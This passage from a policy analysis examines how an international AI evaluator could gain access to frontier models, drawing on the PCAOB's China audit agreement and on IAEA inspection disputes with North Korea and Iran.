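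Some American lawmakers consider the agreement too weak. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott, it lets Beijing control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. In July 2025, Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC and the PCAOB for an urgent briefing on the risks to American investors (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB on Chinese Companies’ Access* (2025)). In February 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether access was "robust", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland (2026) reports in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that Atkins said they would also look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal.

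The agreement also depends on the survival of the body that signed it. When Republicans in Congress proposed closing the PCAOB and giving its work to the SEC, then PCAOB chair Erica Williams warned that none of the board's foreign agreements could be transferred. The SEC would have had to renegotiate them, which might have taken years (CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*). The board survived, but an AI testing treaty should state who inherits the evaluator's rights if its members reorganise it.

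In October 2026, the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). American inspectors were therefore no longer confined to Hong Kong. The visit was part of an effort to preserve the 2022 agreement while Washington examined it more closely (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)).

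### What Chinese developers already submit at home

Chinese officials have more power to test AI models before release than American officials do. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The developer applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and submits its assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can try the model before approving it. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process.

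Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. They draw at least 1,000 at random, and the model must answer at least 90% of those acceptably. The risks include discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and, first on the list, content that violates "core socialist values". An international evaluator would learn little from these results about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

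Under Article 19 of the measures, when officials inspect a service, the developer must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and provide the necessary technical and data support. American warrants impose no such duty to assist. Like the EU's AI Act, though, the measures leave a gap before release, because they don't apply to a model until its developer offers it to the public in mainland China.

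China could therefore carry out much of a testing treaty with its existing offices and powers. It would still need rules on dangerous abilities and on models that are not for sale. Officials must keep the trade secrets they learn confidential, so they would also need new authority to share them with an international body. A Chinese developer is unlikely to block a testing order in court, so the government's willingness to cooperate would matter more than the developer's.

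### Rules that could keep foreign evaluators out

Without the government's approval, a Chinese developer that admitted a foreign or international evaluator could break several laws.

| Rule | What it restricts | Effect on API access | Effect on access to weights and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval | Uncertain | Blocks it if the evaluator counts as such a body |
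| Technology export controls | Exporting listed technology without a licence | Probably none | May require a licence |
| State-secrets law | Revealing classified information | None, unless the answers reveal a secret | Blocks access to anything classified |

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, would be the most obvious obstacle to a request from a foreign regulator. It restricts giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies. China could easily treat the European Commission's AI Office as such a body because it can impose penalties. An evaluator that only ran tests and reported to its member states would fit the description less well, and a private testing company hardly at all. Model weights are clearly data, but it is less clear whether a model's answer, which does not exist until someone asks a question, counts as data "stored" in China. A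 serious violation can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of the company's business licence.

The same article allows access with approval from Chinese authorities, who must handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. China used this approach for the audit papers, which, according to Hogan Lovells, reached American regulators through Chinese authorities in accordance with the Data Security Law. A testing treaty ratified by China would provide the legal basis for access, but Chinese officials would probably insist that access go through them.

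China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. A 2020 revision added "interactive understanding" and other technology for AI interfaces. That wording could cover a language model, though it was probably meant for voice assistants. An exporter of restricted technology needs approval before serious negotiations and a licence after signing the contract. Officials have up to 45 working days in total to decide. China's separate Export Control Law, which covers military and dual-use items, treats giving a controlled item to a foreigner as an export, much like the American deemed-export rule.

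When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights for anyone in the world to download, the government cannot convincingly argue that an evaluator needs an export licence to see the model. That argument would be stronger for unreleased models, training code and data.

State-secrets law is the hardest obstacle to predict. The definition of a state secret includes matters of science, technology and economic development, and the government decides what to classify. Someone who illegally gives state secrets to a foreign organisation can go to prison for life. A developer would be very unlikely to take that risk on its lawyers' advice alone, so it would ask for official permission before showing an evaluator anything sensitive.

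### Testing abroad, with and without consent

There seems to be no public case of a Chinese developer giving a foreign government or an international body access to a model before release. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including by their home governments and other bodies that those governments deem appropriate, so Zhipu can keep this commitment without giving a foreign tester access.

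In the summer of 2026, a delegation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but could not get meetings with some leading technology companies. Observers saw this as a sign of growing Chinese caution about AI, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The visit coincided with an American accusation that the developer Moonshot AI had improperly used Anthropic's models. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, stressed that the commission had called for tighter technology export controls.

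The refusals are weak evidence of whether companies would let an evaluator test their models. The visitors had asked for meetings, not access to models, and a company has reason to avoid people who recommend restrictions on its industry. A technical body with Chinese members might be more successful. Still, the refusals suggest that a foreign evaluator should approach the Chinese government first.

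Foreign testers need no consent to test a model once its weights are public, as in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models. Moonshot and Alibaba have also published the weights of many of their models. Neither the developer nor the Chinese government can stop such a test, and the tester can remove the safeguards and run the model as often as it likes.

But published weights reveal little about the training data, and nothing about stronger models whose weights the company has withheld. Alibaba, for instance, has not published the weights of its largest Qwen-Max models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, foreign evaluators would lose most of what they can now learn without the developers' consent.

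### Whether AI offers a comparable lever

The Congressional Research Service thinks the delisting act probably prompted China to settle, and the timing supports this. Negotiations had produced very little in over a decade, but China signed 20 months after the act became law. Chinese technology shares had also fallen sharply by early 2022, and that March the Chinese government publicly promised to support overseas listings. American investors wanted Chinese shares, but the roughly 200 Chinese companies on US exchanges made up only about 2.5% of the US market's value. Those companies had nowhere equally good to list, since the US market was 2.6 times the size of the mainland and Hong Kong markets combined.

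The threat was also credible because, under the act, the SEC "shall" impose the ban, so neither the SEC nor the PCAOB could drop it in exchange for a concession on another issue. China also gave up relatively little by agreeing to inspections. Audit papers describe past accounts, and the government could keep its most sensitive companies away from inspectors by delisting them in the US. Two weeks before the protocol, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

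A similar threat would affect few of the major developers. Alibaba and Baidu have American listings, but Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Since 2025, American rules have also barred many US investments in private Chinese AI companies, so the US cannot threaten to withdraw that money. The threat would weaken further if Congress restricted Chinese listings for other reasons, because China would have less reason to admit inspectors if its companies could lose their listings anyway. In July 2026, Moolenaar and Scott asked the SEC to consider such restrictions in response to an expanded list of Chinese military companies (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Sen. Rick Scott Call on SEC to Restrict Capital Flows* (2026)).

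Advanced chips are the more obvious source of leverage, and some of the treaty proposals would make access to them depend on certification. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it would mostly have to offer chips as a reward rather than threaten to withhold them. American security officials would resist that, because the same chips would help China train stronger models. Access to foreign customers, especially in the EU, is another possible source of leverage, but a sales ban does not remove model weights that users have already downloaded.

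Reciprocity may matter more to China than any of these. The CSRC described the audit deal as mutual, although it was American inspectors who had been kept out. In AI, China would have a real interest in testing American models, and the United States could offer access to them in return for access to Chinese ones. Congress would have to accept Chinese testers, which would probably be harder than passing a delisting law.

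The audit timetable would be too slow for frontier models even if the penalty were effective, because a government can obstruct inspections for two years before its companies lose their listings. An AI version of the rule could ban sales of any model that its home government had kept from evaluators for 60 days. That might well persuade China to allow API tests of models its companies sell abroad. It would do little to give evaluators access to a model that the Chinese government wanted for its own use, because losing foreign sales would not matter much to the model's owner.

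## States that refused nuclear inspectors: North Korea and Iran

China admitted American audit inspectors when its companies stood to lose their US listings. North Korea and Iran faced much heavier pressure but still kept out nuclear inspectors they had promised by treaty to admit. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has a formal procedure for states that refuse them.

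### From a request to the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then check that the state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* with North Korea follows the standard text for these agreements.

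Most inspections are routine visits to declared material. If the agency considers its information inadequate, it can request a special inspection of other places, but the state must agree. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require the state's agreement.

If the state refuses, article 18 of the agreement lets the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors decide that access is "essential and urgent" and demand it without delay. The state cannot put off this demand by starting arbitration. Under article 19, the Board may also find that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. This finding requires no proof of a weapons programme, and the state cannot challenge it in arbitration.

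*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* sets out the steps for handling a violation under the IAEA's Statute. Inspectors report the violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board makes a formal finding of non-compliance, calls on the state to remedy it, and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can take these three steps together or one at a time.

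Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board can make such decisions by simple majority, so no country has a veto. But the Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can block them. Inspectors cannot enter by force at any step in the procedure.

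### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel on one occasion. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so a sample's americium content shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's samples pointed to several occasions. According to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the analysis suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, and inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea replied that the sites were military.

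On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, then the director general of the IAEA, requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On 25 February, the IAEA Board declared access essential and urgent. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice under an "extraordinary events" clause like those in two of the draft AI treaties.

On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. The Council adopted a resolution on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with the agreement, but imposed no sanctions.

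North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, Western governments considered North Korea still bound by the treaty, while North Korea maintained that it had left and had paused its exit only for talks with the United States. By September, according to a United Nations document, a North Korean minister was telling the International Atomic Energy Agency not to "unilaterally insist on our acceptance of inspection only".

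The IAEA cut off technical help to North Korea in June 1994, and the country gave up its membership in the agency. Inspectors regained some access only through a deal between North Korea and the United States that October. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal postponed questions about North Korea's past plutonium production until much of the reactor project was complete. Nobody finished the reactors, and the special inspection never took place.

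In December 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, because only one day remained of the notice it had given and then suspended in 1993. The legality of this is doubtful, because suspending a notice arguably cancels it, which would have required North Korea to give a new one. The treaty's members have never formally settled the question.

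Withdrawal was a powerful response because, under article 26, the safeguards agreement lasted only while North Korea belonged to the NPT. A valid exit therefore ended both the inspectors' legal right to be there and the duty North Korea had broken. Even the threat of leaving meant that other governments had to offer something to keep North Korea in. The Board referred the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council passed no resolution. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Council imposed broad sanctions five days later.

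### Iran's refusal since June 2025

Iran has refused access without leaving the NPT. The dispute began with uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. In the same resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The Board postponed its report to the UN Security Council.

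Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 25 June, and the president put it into force on 2 July. The law required the Supreme National Security Council's approval for further inspections. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a domestic statute cannot justify breaking a treaty. The Board later stressed that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

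In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. According to an account quoted in World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, the deal covered every facility in Iran and included reports on the bombed ones and the material inside them. Davenport's (2025) *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that in November the Board passed another resolution pressing Iran to comply, and Iran formally cancelled the deal. The resolution may have closed off a way for inspectors to return, although in ten weeks the deal had not got them into a bombed site.

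UN sanctions returned that September by a separate route. The 2015 nuclear deal had suspended them, and the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal contained a "snapback" rule. If a member of the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025, and no such vote passed. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return because it happened by default. Six resolutions came back into force, according to a statement by Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, Kitsell (2025), though Iran, Russia and China dispute this.

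The Board waited almost 15 months after its finding to refer Iran to the Council. Four Western governments said in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement published by the UK government, that the Board was required to report Iran but had repeatedly delayed to give it time, and that Iran's cooperation had not improved. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, before the Board voted. It approved the referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

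Eight days later, an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the restored sanctions received 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The Council discussed the referral on 27 October, and Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *China slams US policy on Iran*).

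By 19 November, Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade, which its guidelines say it should normally verify every month. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Inspectors had been due to visit that plant on the day the first strikes began.

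Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that the agency's information would stay confidential. These objections have some force, since a government under attack has good reason to hide its uranium from enemies who might bomb it. But the safeguards agreement contains no exception for war, and the longer the uranium is missing, the harder it will be for inspectors to find out what happened to it.

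### What the procedure achieved

| Stage | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | February 1993, two suspected waste sites | Since June 2025, the bombed sites |
| Finding of non-compliance | 1 April 1993 | 12 June 2025, for earlier failures |
| Referral to the Security Council | 1 April 1993 | 9 September 2026 |
| Council's response | Resolution of May 1993, without sanctions | Meeting on 27 October 2026 |
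| UN sanctions | October 2006, after a nuclear test | Restored in September 2025 by snapback |
| Entry to the disputed sites | Never | None by 19 November 2026 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency was good at detection, catching North Korea's false declaration 13 years before the country first tested a weapon. Its Board's findings also put the refusals on the public record, so other governments knew who was blocking access. In the dispute over Claude Mythos, governments had to rely on unnamed sources for that information.

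The procedure has sometimes provided grounds for sanctions too. After an earlier referral of Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to cooperate and imposed sanctions when it didn't. Those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted much more intrusive monitoring until the deal began to collapse. In both countries, inspectors gained access through a bargain that gave the government something in return. The Board's findings strengthened the other side's negotiating position but could not secure access on their own.

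North Korea and Iran are also hard cases. The IAEA Board of Governors has found six states in non-compliance, and two of them, Romania and Libya, had already decided to reveal their past violations. The procedure works well for a government that wants to clear its name, as a new government in a developer's home state might well want to.

### Applying the procedure to two AI refusals

Suppose an AI treaty creates an international evaluator with a board like the IAEA's. A developer refuses to give the evaluator API access to a new model, and its home state will not order it to comply because the legislature never passed the necessary statute.

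The board could declare access essential and urgent within days, and then find that the evaluator cannot verify the model's safety. This finding suits a case where the company may only be protecting its trade secrets, because the board would not be accusing anyone of hiding a danger. The board could also find the state non-compliant for failing to act as it had promised. If the treaty only required the state to "ensure" access and the government was already suing the developer, the board should make the first finding and withhold the second.

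Referral to the Security Council would achieve little, because most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, and both have a veto. A rule modelled on the snapback would be more useful. Thirty days after the evaluator reported that it could not test a model, every party would have to ban its sale unless the board voted to allow it. This would put pressure on the developer, which could end the ban by granting access. The ban would not help with a model that the developer used only internally.

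In the second case, the developer is willing to have its model tested, but its home state forbids it, as the United States could have done under its export order of June 2026. The state would be in breach through its own act and could not argue that it had done its best. Fining the developer would be pointless. A sales ban might still be justified, because customers would be using an untested model, but it would pressure the government only through the company's losses. The evaluator would have a cooperative owner, an advantage the IAEA lacked in North Korea, and the owner could give it a copy of the government's order if the law allowed.

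A developer's home state would probably cite national security to refuse an evaluation, much as North Korea called its waste sites military. North Korea's agreement let it ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on North Korean premises, without taking it away. An AI treaty could let states ask for model weights to be examined in the same way, which would make a complete refusal harder to justify. But a broad power to deny inspections, like the one the US chemical weapons statute gives the president, would let the state refuse anyway.

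The treaty should also require a state that withdraws to keep giving access to every model whose training began before it gave notice. North Korea's exit was so effective because the opposite rule applied. With this change, withdrawal would not cancel a pending test. The state might ignore its duty, but the other parties would still have a clear legal basis for banning the model.

Iran's complaint about confidentiality would also apply to AI. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. A government that expected such strikes would hesitate to tell the evaluator where its data centres were.

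### Private owners and movable models

Both comparisons are limited because the governments that refused inspection owned the disputed nuclear sites. North Korea's waste stores had no private owner, so the case provides no evidence about whether a state can make an unwilling company comply. An AI developer can sue its government, lobby it to drop the demand, or move its work abroad, and its employees may talk to the evaluator.

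The second difference is that model weights can be copied. Nuclear inspectors compare the material that should be at a plant with what they measure there, and a shortfall means that something is missing. The IAEA has lost track of uranium in Iran, but that uranium cannot be duplicated. Model weights can probably fit on a few portable drives, and copying them leaves the original unchanged, so an evaluator could test the declared copy and have no way of knowing that another was running in a different country.

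A refusal also causes harm sooner in AI. North Korea's waste would still have held evidence of past plutonium production years later, whereas a developer can delete its training logs in minutes. A leading developer would have released several new models in the 15 months that the Board took to refer Iran. Data centres and their chips are much harder to move than model weights, so an evaluator without access to a model might still learn something by monitoring the hardware.
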